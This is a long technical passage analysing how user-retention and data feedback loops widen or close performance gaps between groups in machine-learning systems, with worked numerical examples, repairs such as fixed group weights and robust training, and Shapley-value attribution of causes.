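Hashimoto and colleagues model the participation loop by counting the users in each group. If group $k$ has $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ users in round $t$, then in the next round it has

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the average loss the system causes the group, such as its error rate, and $b_k$ is the number of new arrivals. The retention function $\nu$ gives the share of users who stay at that level of loss. A group with 1,000 users, 80% retention and 150 arrivals will have 950 users next round. The developer then trains the next version on the current users, which changes each group's loss and therefore how many of its users stay.

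The groups are in balance when these steps leave their sizes unchanged. What matters then is whether the growth factor is above one, so that a small disturbance, such as one group losing a few users by chance, gets larger each round. With several groups there are several ways to upset the balance, and the largest factor decides whether it is stable. (Mathematically, this is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix of the update's derivatives.)

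For $K$ groups of equal size with equal loss $R$, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the balance is unstable if

$$\rho_{\max}\big(\nabla L\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L^{\top}\big) \;>\; \frac{K\,\big(1-\nu(R)\big)}{|\nu'(R)|}$$

$\nabla L$ is the rate at which each group's loss changes with the model's parameters, and $H$ is the curvature of the overall loss. Together they determine how much a small shift in the groups' shares changes their losses, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest such effect. On the right, $1-\nu$ is the share of users who leave each round, and $|\nu'|$ is how fast retention falls as loss rises. High turnover helps stability because newcomers replace the people who made up the imbalance. The balance is less stable when users react sharply to poor service.

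### The simplest case

Suppose the same number of new users arrive from each of two groups. One group wants a very formal style, coded +1, and the other wants a very informal one, coded −1. The system gives everyone the average of its users' preferences, and each person's loss is the squared distance between that average and their own preference. When the groups are equal in size, the average is 0 and everyone's loss is 1.

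Now suppose each group has $N$ users at this balance, and by chance the first gains $d$ users while the second loses $d$. The average moves from 0 to $d/N$. The first group's loss falls to about $1 - 2d/N$, so its retention rises by about $2|\nu'|d/N$. Its size in the next round is

$$(N+d)\left(\nu + 2|\nu'|\frac{d}{N}\right) + b \;\approx\; N + \big(\nu + 2|\nu'|\big)\,d$$

because $N\nu + b = N$ at the balance, and the term in $d^2$ is negligible. The growth factor is therefore $\nu + 2|\nu'|$, with both parts evaluated at a loss of 1. The first part is the extra users who simply stay on. The second comes from the better service that the larger group now receives.

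| Retention function | Share who stay at a loss of 1 | Slope $\lvert\nu'\rvert$ | Growth factor | A lead of 10 users after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{-R}$ | 37% | 0.37 | 1.10 | 27 users |
| $0.6 - 0.1R$ | 50% | 0.10 | 0.70 | Less than 1 user |

The general condition gives the same results. Its left side is 4 in this example, and its right side is about 3.4 for the first function and 10 for the second. Both functions are plausible guesses, but they lead to opposite forecasts.

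Under the first function, the imbalance keeps growing until one group dominates. With 1,000 arrivals per group each round, the groups balance at about 1,580 users each. Once one group becomes larger, the smaller one shrinks to about 1,020 users, nearly all newcomers, because only 2% stay for a second round. The larger group eventually loses almost nobody and grows by nearly 1,000 users a round. The smaller group's share of the data therefore approaches zero, although the group never disappears.

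An analyst can't tell from average retention alone whether the lead will grow or settle. At 50% retention, the lead grows only if the slope is above 0.25. At 90% retention, a slope above 0.05 is enough, because most of an imbalance carries over from one round to the next. A product with loyal users can therefore be less stable than one with high turnover.

The outcome also depends on how sharply the system responds to a majority. If it minimises absolute distance instead of squared distance, it gives the median preference, which jumps to +1 as soon as the first group is larger by one person. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that no retention function can then stabilise a balance between the groups.

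### Estimating the growth factor for a real system

The same derivation works for other systems with two equal groups. Let $s$ be the rate at which a group's loss falls as its share of the training data rises. The growth factor is then

$$g = \nu + \frac{s\,|\nu'|}{2}$$

In the example above, $s$ is 4. An analyst can estimate $s$ by retraining on different mixes of the groups' data, and $|\nu'|$ by randomly varying the quality of service and counting who returns. Suppose 90% of users stay from one version to the next, a ten-point rise in dissatisfaction lowers retention by two points (a slope of 0.2), and each extra point of data share lowers a group's dissatisfaction by 0.3 points. The growth factor is then $0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2/2 = 0.93$, so a lead halves in about ten rounds. But if the retention data are also consistent with a slope of 0.8, the factor could be 1.02 and the lead would grow,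 so the analyst should report the range as well as the best estimate.

Policy optimisation can change $s$ a great deal. Suppose again that two groups each want a different answer, and that every version starts from the same reference policy, which gives each answer half the time. In the ideal solution, $s$ is $1/\beta$ near an even split, where β is the penalty strength. If 95% of users stay when they always get their favourite and 85% stay when they never do, the growth factor is 0.95 when β is 1 and 1.4 when β is 0.1. It exceeds one when β is below 0.5. A developer could therefore turn a shrinking gap into a growing one just by lowering β, even if the users and their reasons for leaving stay the same.

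Drawing some of the data from a fixed panel, split evenly between the groups, weakens the loop because the panel doesn't shrink. In the ±1 example with $e^{-R}$, the growth factor falls below one when the panel supplies just over 14% of the data. In the example with β = 0.1, the panel would have to supply more than 80%.

These calculations assume that new arrivals don't depend on who already uses the system. If newcomers join through friends and colleagues, so that their mix matches that of current users, they preserve the imbalance instead of diluting it. The growth factor then becomes $1 + s|\nu'|/2$, which is above one whenever users react to poor service at all and more data improves a group's service.

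*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) simulates 1,000 users with arrivals of this kind. The population starts with 495 people in one group and 505 in the other, drifts towards the second group, then stabilises at a skewed mix. The second group also has a 50% chance of receiving a recommendation, against 40% for the first. The simulation therefore shows that a lasting difference in service can skew the population, but not whether the near-even start would have been unstable without that difference.

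### Checking the textbook's figures

The Stanford chapter describes the same loop with a different equation. The system queries each group in proportion to the quality of help it currently gives them, and quality is the number of queries raised to the power of 1.2. If one group starts with 1.1 times the quality of the other, the ratio after $T$ rounds is

$$1.1^{\,1.2^{T}}$$

According to the chapter, a 10% advantage grows to 40% after 15 rounds. The chapter also describes a 10% sampling bias becoming a 40% performance gap after a single cycle. Neither figure follows from the equation, which gives a lead of 12% after one round, about 41% after seven, and a ratio of 4.3 to 1 after 15. The 15-round figure accompanies a simulation that may use a gentler curve, since an exponent of about 1.09 would produce a 40% lead after 15 rounds.

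| Exponent | Lead after 1 round | After 7 rounds | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 12% | 41% | 334% |

As with the growth factor, whether the gap widens depends on whether the exponent is above one. An exponent of 1.2 means that doubling a group's data makes the help it receives 2.3 times as good. Learning curves usually flatten as data accumulates, so this can't hold for long, though it might describe an early stage in which the system is useless until it has enough data.

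One of the chapter's exercises uses a curve that does flatten. Quality is $1 - e^{-0.01q}$ after $q$ queries, and both groups start with 100 queries. Seniors start with a quality of 1.0 and juniors with 0.9. Each group's number of queries then changes with the ratio of its quality to its starting quality, raised to the power of 1.2. The task is to work out whether the gap grows or shrinks over ten rounds.

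| Round | Quality for seniors | Quality for juniors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The gap closes in one round and then reverses, and the system becomes almost useless to everyone. The starting values cause this, because both groups start with a higher quality than their data can sustain. On the exercise's learning curve, 100 queries support a quality of only 0.63. The seniors' lead also brings them no extra queries, because the rule compares each group only with its own past.

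A consistent version starts both groups at the quality their queries support, then disturbs one slightly. The growth factor is 1.2 times the percentage gain in quality from 1% more queries. With 100 queries per group, that gain is 0.58%, so the factor is 0.70 and the difference fades. With ten queries, the gain is 0.95%, so the factor is 1.14 and the difference grows. The factor crosses 1 at about 35 queries, where quality is only 30% of its maximum. On this curve, feedback amplifies differences most when the system has little data on either group, and a developer can stop the growth by getting both groups past the steep part of the curve. Assuming a curve without measuring it largely determines the forecast.

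### Where the shares settle

Knowing whether the growth factor is above or below one isn't enough to predict whether a group will vanish or the gap will close. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* studies what eventually happens to the groups, again counting each group as its retained users plus new arrivals. Its main condition is that when one group's share rises, the next system retains more of that group and fewer of the other. Under this condition, if the groups start in the same ratio as their arrivals and both grow at first, then once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling.

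This can still end at a finite ratio. With fixed distributions and three of the decision rules it studies, the paper proves that the groups' sizes approach

$$\frac{N_a}{N_b} \;\to\; \frac{b_a}{b_b} \times \frac{1-\nu_b}{1-\nu_a}$$

where $\nu_a$ and $\nu_b$ are the final retention rates. The ratio of users is the ratio of arrivals multiplied by the inverse ratio of departure rates. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, 5% of the favoured group eventually leaves each round and 15% of the other, so equal arrivals lead to a split of 75:25. The smaller group keeps a quarter of the users but almost never gets its preferred answer.

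When groups arrive in unequal numbers, a lasting gap can remain even if poor service reduces retention only slightly. In the ±1 example with $0.6 - 0.1R$, a group that supplies 20% of newcomers settles at about 13% of users. An analyst should therefore calculate the final shares as well as the growth factor.

Equalising the errors that drive people away keeps the groups' shares steady. In the paper's simulations, other fairness rules left mostly one group in the system, sometimes the one with fewer arrivals. Under one of those rules, a small change in arrivals led to a very different final mix. A group's decline can speed up if people also slowly change how they present themselves in response to the system's decisions. All these dynamics are assumptions, including those in the paper's test on census income data, which has no record of anyone leaving.

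### Training for the worst case

Equalising losses requires group labels. Hashimoto and colleagues avoid this with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains the model to do well on the worst plausible reweighting of its data. The worst-case loss is

$$\max_{Q:\; D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\,\le\, r} \;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\text{loss}\big], \qquad r = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}} - 1\right)^2$$

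where $P$ is the data as collected and $Q$ is a reweighted version. The chi-squared divergence $D_{\chi^2}$ measures how far the weights have moved. The developer chooses $\alpha_{\min}$, the size of the smallest group to protect. If it is 0.2, $r$ is 16, which is enough for $Q$ to consist entirely of any group that makes up at least a fifth of the data. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as large as any such group's loss, and reducing it limits them all.

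In practice, training ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold and penalises the square of the excess above it. With a threshold of 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.4 has no influence, and the gradient of one with a loss of 1.5 gets ten times the weight of one with a loss of 0.6. In the ±1 example, a system that minimised the worst group's loss would keep giving 0 however the shares changed. The growth factor would then be $\nu$, or 0.37 with the first retention function.

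Robust training stopped the collapse in the two-group classifier simulation described earlier. Under ordinary training, accuracy on the smaller group collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs, while robust training kept it at about 80%.

#### The autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method with people. They trained ten simple autocomplete systems on tweets, using five mixes of African American and Standard American English and both training methods. Each of 1,000 online workers then used one system to retype ten tweets written in one of the two dialects. The workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use such suggestions for their own writing, with a "yes" counted as retention.

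Robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85 for African American English, while results for Standard American English fell only slightly. The smaller group ended up more satisfied than the larger one, apparently because workers valued help with slang more than with common words, so the training loss did not quite match what people cared about.

The researchers simulated the feedback because a live experiment would have cost too much. They interpolated between the survey results for the five mixes and put the resulting curves into the user-count equation. No worker left the service, came back, or supplied data to a second version. The researchers also assigned the dialect, so a worker retyping African American English might not have spoken it. The study measured a link between the training mix and people's stated willingness to use a system. Each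 combination of system and dialect had 50 workers, so a retention figure of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points.

#### Why noisy labels are a problem

Robust training gives extra weight to examples with high loss, including mistakes. Suppose a reward model gives a 90% chance to the answer most people choose. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.11 when someone picks that answer and 2.30 when someone picks the other one. With a loss threshold of 0.5, the model trains only on choices of the less popular answer. Some of those choices may come from a neglected minority and others from annotators who clicked the wrong button, but the loss is the same for both.

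Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that an attacker could create data that resembles a minority. They leave open whether a method can both protect unknown groups and resist such noise. The repeated judgments used earlier to estimate each group's ceiling would help, because people with a real minority preference should make the same choice again. The groups the method protects may also differ from those a developer has a duty to protect, so the method can't replace measuring the gap for known groups.

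### When the model's outputs become its data

For the output loop, *Data Feedback Loops* studies a dataset that grows each round by $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the current model. Suppose each model's bias exceeds that of its training data by at most δ. In the long run, a share $k/(m+k)$ of the data carries the model's bias and the rest carries none, so the model's extra bias $B$ satisfies

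$$B \;\le\; \frac{k}{m+k}\,B + \delta \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad B \;\le\; \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The total bias can reach five times δ if models label 80% of the new data, and twice δ if they label 50%. It stays bounded over any number of rounds as long as people keep supplying some of the labels and δ doesn't grow with the dataset.

The experiments show how strongly the growth of bias depends on δ. In an image dataset where half the pictures were dogs, the models' predictions closely matched the proportions in the data. After 90 rounds with 80% model labels, the share predicted as dogs had risen by only 0.8 points. In a second dataset, people had labelled the subject as female in about 70% of the images for certain activities, but the first model predicted female 90% of the time. With δ at 20 points, the bound allows any result up to 100%, and after 16 rounds the share predicted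 as female was 97%. When people labelled half the new examples, it still reached 95%.

Bias grows little when a model's outputs reproduce the proportions in its training data, which sampling from its predictions tends to do. If two-thirds of a set of indistinguishable pictures show nurses and one-third show doctors, sampling preserves that ratio, while choosing the likeliest label gives "nurse" every time. The dog classifier always gave its likeliest label, but according to the paper, classifiers that fit their training data almost exactly can still behave like samplers. In text generation, explicit sampling was more stable than searching for the most probable text. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with the search. The rise with the search exceeded the bound, so a small first-round error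 does not always mean that later bias will stay small. In preference training, the closest parallel to always choosing the likeliest output is an AI judge that always picks the majority's answer and whose verdicts become the next round's labels.

#### Users choosing among the model's answers

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a loop in which users pick their favourites from a model's outputs and the next version trains on those picks. Users' tastes also drift towards what the model shows them. They prove that if the model trains only on those picks, any one kind of output can take over completely, given a large enough head start in both the model and users' tastes. In a simulation with an image generator, airplanes grew from about 10% of outputs to over 95% in 20 rounds when the simulated users initially preferred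 them, and cats took over when the users initially preferred cats.

Mixing in enough outside data leads to a single outcome regardless of the starting point. With 90% real images in every round, all ten categories stayed close to equal in both simulations. But Wei and colleagues prove this result only under a condition far stricter than the one in their experiments. Model outputs must make up less than a sixth of the data even if users choose almost at random, and less than about one part in ten billion with the sharp preferences used in the simulations. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the stable runs, which are evidence about one simulated system.

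The choice of outside data also affects the cost. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four categories to keep at least 8% of the outputs, and made those categories expensive to collect. Evenly mixed real data missed this target when it made up half of the training set, but met it at 80%. A mix weighted towards the four categories met the target when it made up only a third of the training set, at about two-thirds of the cost of the even mix that worked. A developer could similarly concentrate new human data on the options that a small group wants.

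#### Restarting or continuing from the last version

A developer can also make the gap grow by training each version on top of the last. Suppose a fixed panel splits 60:40 for answer A and β is 1. If every version restarts from the same 50:50 reference policy, each gives A 60% of the time. If each version uses the previous one as its reference, the odds of A are multiplied by 1.5 every round, because the same panel preferences are applied again. A's share goes from 60% to 69% to 77%, and reaches 98% after ten rounds, the same as after one round with β at 0.1.

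In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in language models. They gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or cynicism about people, and trained each new version on the previous version's outputs. When they restarted from the original model each time and trained it to imitate answers or documents, the trait usually faded or stayed the same. In the document experiments, it grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. Those cases were also fragile. In one of them, adding two examples to the initial training set made the trait decline instead of grow.

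With DPO, the trait grew reliably when each version was trained from the previous one, but mostly didn't when training restarted from the original model. In the main setup, the researchers labelled the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, which assumes that users keep favouring the newer style. Roe and colleagues measured traits, not gaps between groups, but their results suggest that restarting is a simple precaution. A developer who can't restart should at least calculate how far the model has moved from the first version, because each round's penalty limits only the movement within that round.

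### Evidence from systems in use

No published study appears to have measured the whole participation loop in a deployed assistant or recommender. Such a study would have to track whether people in poorly served groups leave, and how their leaving changes the next version's data and its results for those same groups. Existing evidence covers only parts of the loop or concerns different outcomes.

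*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) comes closest to observing a feedback loop between people and a deployed language model. It analysed logs of conversations with GPT models and found sudden, lasting drops in the conceptual diversity of users' messages after new versions came out. These drops are consistent with a loop in which models learn from people and then influence what they write, but they could also have occurred because new versions attracted different users or tasks. The study measured overall message diversity, so it doesn't show whether some groups received worse answers than others.

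*Oh, Behave!* (2024) examines how feedback in music recommenders affects the balance between local and US-produced music over the long term. It measures the mismatch between the countries that the music in users' listening histories comes from and those that their recommendations come from. A growing mismatch would be a reason to expect dissatisfaction in some countries, but the measure doesn't record who stops listening.

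Surveys of who uses AI provide evidence about participation. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) reports the shares of men and of women who used generative AI frequently in 2023 and 2024. The last column below gives women's share of frequent users, assuming equal numbers of men and women in the population.

| Use | Year | Men | Women | Gap in points | Women's share of frequent users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
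| Personal | 2023 | 14.3% | 9.7% | 4.6 | 40% |
| Personal | 2024 | 20.4% | 14.7% | 5.7 | 42% |
| Work | 2023 | 11.5% | 8.0% | 3.5 | 41% |
| Work | 2024 | 15.2% | 13.0% | 2.2 | 46% |

In the feedback model, a group's influence on training depends on its share of users. Women's share rose for both kinds of use, even though the gap in personal use widened in percentage points. These figures therefore give no sign that women were dropping out of the data over that year. They don't rule out a participation loop, because rapid adoption can hide departures and the survey didn't compare the quality of the answers men and women received.

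## A complete analysis worked through with numbers

This example uses an invented pipeline, small enough to check in a spreadsheet, to show how under-sampling, misfit and feedback combine. Its figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real system.

### The pipeline

The example reuses the two groups from the feedback model, in which A wants a very formal style (+1) and B a very informal one (−1). The developer undersamples B, collecting judgments from its users at half the rate used for A's, so B's relative sampling rate $s$ is 0.5. The developer also estimates B's position as −0.6 instead of −1, perhaps because none of the answers shown to users are very informal. This second error is misfit, and $m = 0.6$ is the absolute value of the estimated position.

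If A has $a$ users and B has $b$, the system gives everyone the average of the positions in its data:

$$\theta = \frac{a - m\,s\,b}{a + s\,b}$$

A's loss is $(1-\theta)^2$ and B's is $(1+\theta)^2$, so the gap is $4\theta$. Both groups start with 2,000 users. After each round, a group with loss $R$ keeps a share $0.6 - 0.1R$ of its users and gains 1,000 newcomers. If the developer had made neither mistake, $\theta$ would be 0, half of each group would leave every round, and newcomers would exactly replace them.

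With both mistakes, the first version has $\theta = (2000-600)/(2000+1000) = 0.467$. A's loss is 0.28 and B's is 2.15, so 57% of A's users stay but only 38% of B's. The second version therefore learns from 2,143 users in A and 1,770 in B, which moves $\theta$ further towards A.

| Round | Users in A | Users in B | θ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.467 | 1.87 |
| 1 | 2,143 | 1,770 | 0.532 | 2.13 |
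| 2 | 2,239 | 1,646 | 0.570 | 2.28 |
| 3 | 2,302 | 1,582 | 0.591 | 2.36 |
| Settled | 2,412 | 1,511 | 0.618 | 2.47 |

The gap stops growing when each group loses exactly 1,000 users a round. At that point, A has $1000/(0.4 + 0.1(1-\theta)^2)$ users and B has $1000/(0.4 + 0.1(1+\theta)^2)$. Putting these into the formula for $\theta$ gives

$$1.5\,\theta^3 + 0.3\,\theta^2 + 4.9\,\theta - 3.5 = 0$$

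which has one real solution, 0.618. The settled gap therefore doesn't depend on how many users each group had at the start. B ends up with 39% of the users but only 24% of the data.

### Switching the causes on and off

To see what each cause contributes, the analyst runs the model with every combination of causes switched on and off. Setting $s$ to 1 removes under-sampling, setting $m$ to 1 removes misfit, and holding both groups at 2,000 users removes feedback.

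| Mistakes present | Gap without feedback | Settled gap with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Under-sampling | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Misfit | 0.80 | 1.17 |
| Both | 1.87 | 2.47 |

Feedback alone produces no gap, because the groups start equal and the growth factor is below one. But when the developer makes both mistakes, feedback adds 0.61 to the gap.

Under-sampling and misfit together produce a gap of 1.87, less than the 2.13 they would produce if their effects were additive. Misfit adds 0.80 to the gap when B is fully sampled but only 0.53 when B is half sampled, because the system then has fewer of B's judgments to misread.

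Feedback also multiplies larger gaps by smaller factors. It multiplies a very small gap by about 1.67, the misfit gap by 1.46 and the gap from both mistakes by 1.33. The multiplier falls because $\theta$ can't go above 1, however large A's majority becomes. An analyst who measured each cause separately and then added or multiplied the results would get the wrong total.

### Dividing the gap between the causes

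An analyst can start with no causes, add them one at a time and record how much the gap grows at each step. The growth recorded for each cause depends on the order in which the causes are added. Small discrepancies in the table come from rounding.

| Order of adding the causes | Under-sampling | Misfit | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-sampling, misfit, feedback | 1.33 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Under-sampling, feedback, misfit | 1.33 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
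| Misfit, under-sampling, feedback | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Misfit, feedback, under-sampling | 1.31 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Feedback, under-sampling, misfit | 1.96 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Feedback, misfit, under-sampling | 1.31 | 1.17 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **1.38** | **0.72** | **0.37** |

The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff between players. For cause $i$ out of $N$ causes, the formula is

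$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ is the set of causes already added and $v$ is the gap they produce. The shares always sum to the whole gap. Economists have used a version of this method to divide up income inequality, and *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) adapts that version to find which of a model's input features drive unfairness between groups.

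In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) apply Shapley values to a problem closer to this one, explaining why a model performs worse in one setting than in another. They treat each process that generates the data as a player and switch it from its old form to its new one. They show that dividing responsibility among the processes correctly requires knowing what causes what. In one of their examples, a model's error rises by the same amount whether the inputs shifted and changed the outcomes or the outcomes shifted and changed the inputs, but the rise should be attributed to a different process in each case. It is generally impossible to tell from the data alone which happened.

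*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes adding the causes in a single causal order, which takes one calculation per cause. Shapley values need every combination of causes, which takes only eight runs with three causes but 1,024 with ten. If the analyst here followed the order of the pipeline, feedback would get 0.61 instead of 0.37, because it would come last and get all the credit for its interactions with the other two causes.

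#### What the shares don't say

A factor's Shapley value doesn't measure how much fixing that factor would shrink the gap. Misfit has nearly twice feedback's share, but removing misfit would shrink the gap by 0.51 and removing feedback would shrink it by 0.61. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Each share is an average over many hypothetical comparisons, and the effect of a particular action is only one of them. A developer choosing what to fix should look at the effect of each fix on the current pipeline.

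The shares also depend on how the analyst lists the causes. If the analyst treats under-sampling and misfit as a single cause, "poor data about B", there are only two orders to average, and feedback's share falls from 0.37 to 0.30 even though the pipeline is the same.

For the same reasons, the shares only describe how the gap in this model varies as the analyst flips three switches, starting from a baseline the analyst chose. They don't measure blame, which depends on facts outside the model, such as who knew about the problem, who could have prevented it and who had a duty to. The share would be 1.38 whether B's low sampling rate came from a careless recruitment plan or from B's members turning down requests for feedback. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), which reviews numerical measures of responsibility, points out that such a number may have no meaning beyond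 ranking the causes. Even the ranking is doubtful here, since misfit and feedback swap places when the question is what to repair. People may still read too much into the figures. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood a popular Shapley tool but relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for release.

### Comparing repairs

The same model can test repairs. The figures below are for the settled state.

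| Repair | A's loss | B's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 2.62 | 2.47 |
| Better fit ($m = 1$) | 0.26 | 2.22 | 1.96 |
| Equal sampling rates ($s = 1$) | 0.50 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| Fixed equal group weights | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.80 |
| Equal sampling rates and better fit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Fixed equal group weights and better fit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

At launch, both groups have 2,000 users, so equal sampling rates and fixed equal weights both give $\theta = (1-0.6)/2 = 0.2$ and a gap of 0.80. But B is still worse served because of the misfit, and after one round it has 1,912 users to A's 2,072. With equal sampling rates, each user counts equally, so B's influence falls to 48% and the gap rises to 0.93. The gap settles at 1.17, when B has 44% of the users. With fixed weights, B's influence stays at half however many of its members leave, so the gap stays at 0.80.

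The difference is larger if the developer acts late. If the gap has already settled at 2.47, equal sampling rates cut it to 1.54 at first, and to 1.17 only as B's users return. Fixed weights cut it to 0.80 immediately but reduce the effective sample size somewhat. Half is a defensible weight for B because B supplies half of the newcomers. If B supplied a fifth, a developer who wanted to represent everyone interested in the system could fix the weights at 80:20.

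According to the Stanford chapter, no repair at a single stage prevents bias from compounding. In this model, fixed weights do prevent it, because the next version no longer depends on who left. But they don't close the gap, so the chapter's advice to combine repairs still holds. The chapter also suggests periodically resetting a system so that it serves all groups equally. If the developer resets $\theta$ to 0 for one round after the gap has settled, the gap returns to 2.18 in the next round, because the reset leaves both mistakes in place.

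An audit can also miss misfit. With fixed weights, a developer who trusts the −0.6 reading would calculate B's loss as $(-0.6-0.2)^2 = 0.64$, the same as A's, and report no gap. B's actual loss is 1.44, which the developer can discover only by asking B's members to rate the answers.

All these repairs assume that everyone gets the same style. If the system could recognise each user's group and give A's members +1 and B's −0.6, the losses would be 0 and 0.16, far lower for both groups than under any repair in the table. *Stay or Stray* (2026) studies a recommender that can distinguish its users in this way, and proves that it can end up keeping all the users in both groups if the groups are different enough. The groups' disagreement, which causes the trouble when everyone gets the same style, helps this recommender tell them apart.

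### Changing the retention function

We have so far assumed that the share of users who stay falls in a straight line as loss rises, with a slope of 0.1. That slope was a guess, but moderate changes to it don't alter the conclusions. If half of users still stay at a loss of 1, the settled gap is 2.15 with a slope of 0.05 and 2.79 with a slope of 0.15, and the repairs rank in the same order in both cases.

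They no longer hold if the retention function is $e^{-R}$, as in the two-group example of Hashimoto and colleagues. With both mistakes, the gap still starts at 1.87 but reaches 3.70 after ten rounds, when A has more than 10,000 users and B has about 1,030. The gap keeps rising towards its maximum of 4.

| Repair | Long-run gap with $0.6 - 0.1R$ | Long-run gap with $e^{-R}$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.47 | 4 |
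| Better fit | 1.96 | 4 |
| Equal sampling rates | 1.17 | 4 |
| Equal sampling rates and better fit | 0 | 0 only in perfect balance |
| Fixed equal group weights | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fixed equal group weights and better fit | 0 | 0 |

Equal sampling rates cut the gap by more than half under the first function but have no long-run effect on it under the second. Adding a better fit corrects both mistakes but leaves the unstable balance described earlier. Only the repairs that stop participation from affecting training work under both functions. A developer who doesn't know how users respond to poor service therefore has good reason to choose fixed weights, even if they expect the milder function to be right.

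The Shapley values change too. Feedback becomes the largest cause at 1.69, followed by under-sampling at 1.29 and misfit at 1.02. These figures assume that feedback alone produces no gap, which is true only if the groups stay exactly equal. If A begins with one extra user, feedback alone eventually produces a gap of 4, and its share rises to 3.02. Because one user can change the shares this much, they are not worth reporting without stating that assumption.

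*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of test. It simulates a system under many combinations of design choices and assumptions about its surroundings, then uses regression to rank the choices and assumptions by their effect on long-term unfairness. In a simulation of bank lending with 768 combinations, the bank's decision rule accounted for 77% of the variation. In a simulation of predictive policing, 69% of the variation came from an assumption about the outside world, namely the rate at which police discover crime outside predicted hotspots.

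She and colleagues argue that the model of the surroundings needn't be accurate, because the aim is to find which factors matter, not to forecast. That is reasonable, but the tool can rank only the assumptions an analyst thinks to vary. For example, an analyst who tried a hundred straight-line retention functions with slopes between 0.05 and 0.15 would conclude that retention hardly affects the choice of repair.

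Their ranking also uses the largest increase in unfairness over its starting level. By that measure, the bank's profit-maximising rule did better than one designed for equal opportunity, but a rule that starts unfair has less room to get worse. In the two-group example, fixed weights without a better fit would get a perfect score because the gap starts at 0.80 and stays there.

### From the simulation to a real pipeline

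A causal diagram helps an analyst work out what each switch in the simulation means in practice. It has a box for each quantity and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here, the arrows run from a group's users to its judgments, then to the position the system learns, the answers it gives, the group's loss and the group's users in the next round. These diagrams can't contain loops, so the analyst draws each round separately and links it to the next. Creager and colleagues redrew the user-retention model of Hashimoto and colleagues this way, along with other published models of fairness over time.

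Each box has an equation that calculates it from the boxes pointing to it. An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) distinguishes hard interventions, which set a quantity to a constant, from soft ones, which change how it depends on its causes. The two repairs that looked alike at launch differ in this way. Equal sampling rates are a soft intervention because B's influence still depends on how many users it has. Fixed equal weights are a hard intervention because they set B's influence to half, which deletes the arrow from its users to its influence.

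| Change in the simulation | Part of the diagram it changes | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Raise $s$ to 1 | How B's users become judgments | Ask the same share of each group's users |
| Raise $m$ to 1 | How B's judgments become a learned position | Show really informal answers, collect new judgments and retrain |
| Fix the group weights | The link from user numbers to influence | Reweight each group to half of the total in every round |
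| Hold user numbers constant | The link from loss to the next round's users | Train on a panel that keeps its original mix |
| Add newcomers to B | The number of arrivals | Recruit more users from B |

The analyst can also use the diagram to see when ordinary records will give the wrong value for an arrow. Suppose people who use the system for routine work get better answers and would have stayed anyway. Their records would make good service look more effective at keeping users than it is. Creager and colleagues study a similar problem in simulated lending, where a bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. To predict the results of a new lending rule, they combined a prediction of each applicant's outcome with a correction for how likely the old rule was to approve them. The combined method was more accurate for both groups than prediction alone, but it requires the old rule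 to be partly random. Similarly, a pipeline that has never sent B's members good answers has no records of how they would respond to them.

The misfit is hard to estimate for a related reason. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that when people write their own prompts, their aims affect both what they ask and which answers they prefer. They tested this on a version of the Helpful and Harmless data with artificial labels for how each pair of answers would fare under the other aim, and told the reward models which aim each judge had. When the training data paired each aim with only one kind of prompt, the models' accuracy fell below 55% on the pairings missing from that data. Accuracy improved as the training data mixed aims and kinds of prompt. If B's members mostly ask for casual chat and A's for business letters, a developer could mistake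 a difference in tasks for a difference in taste. Giving both groups the same randomly chosen prompts would separate these effects.

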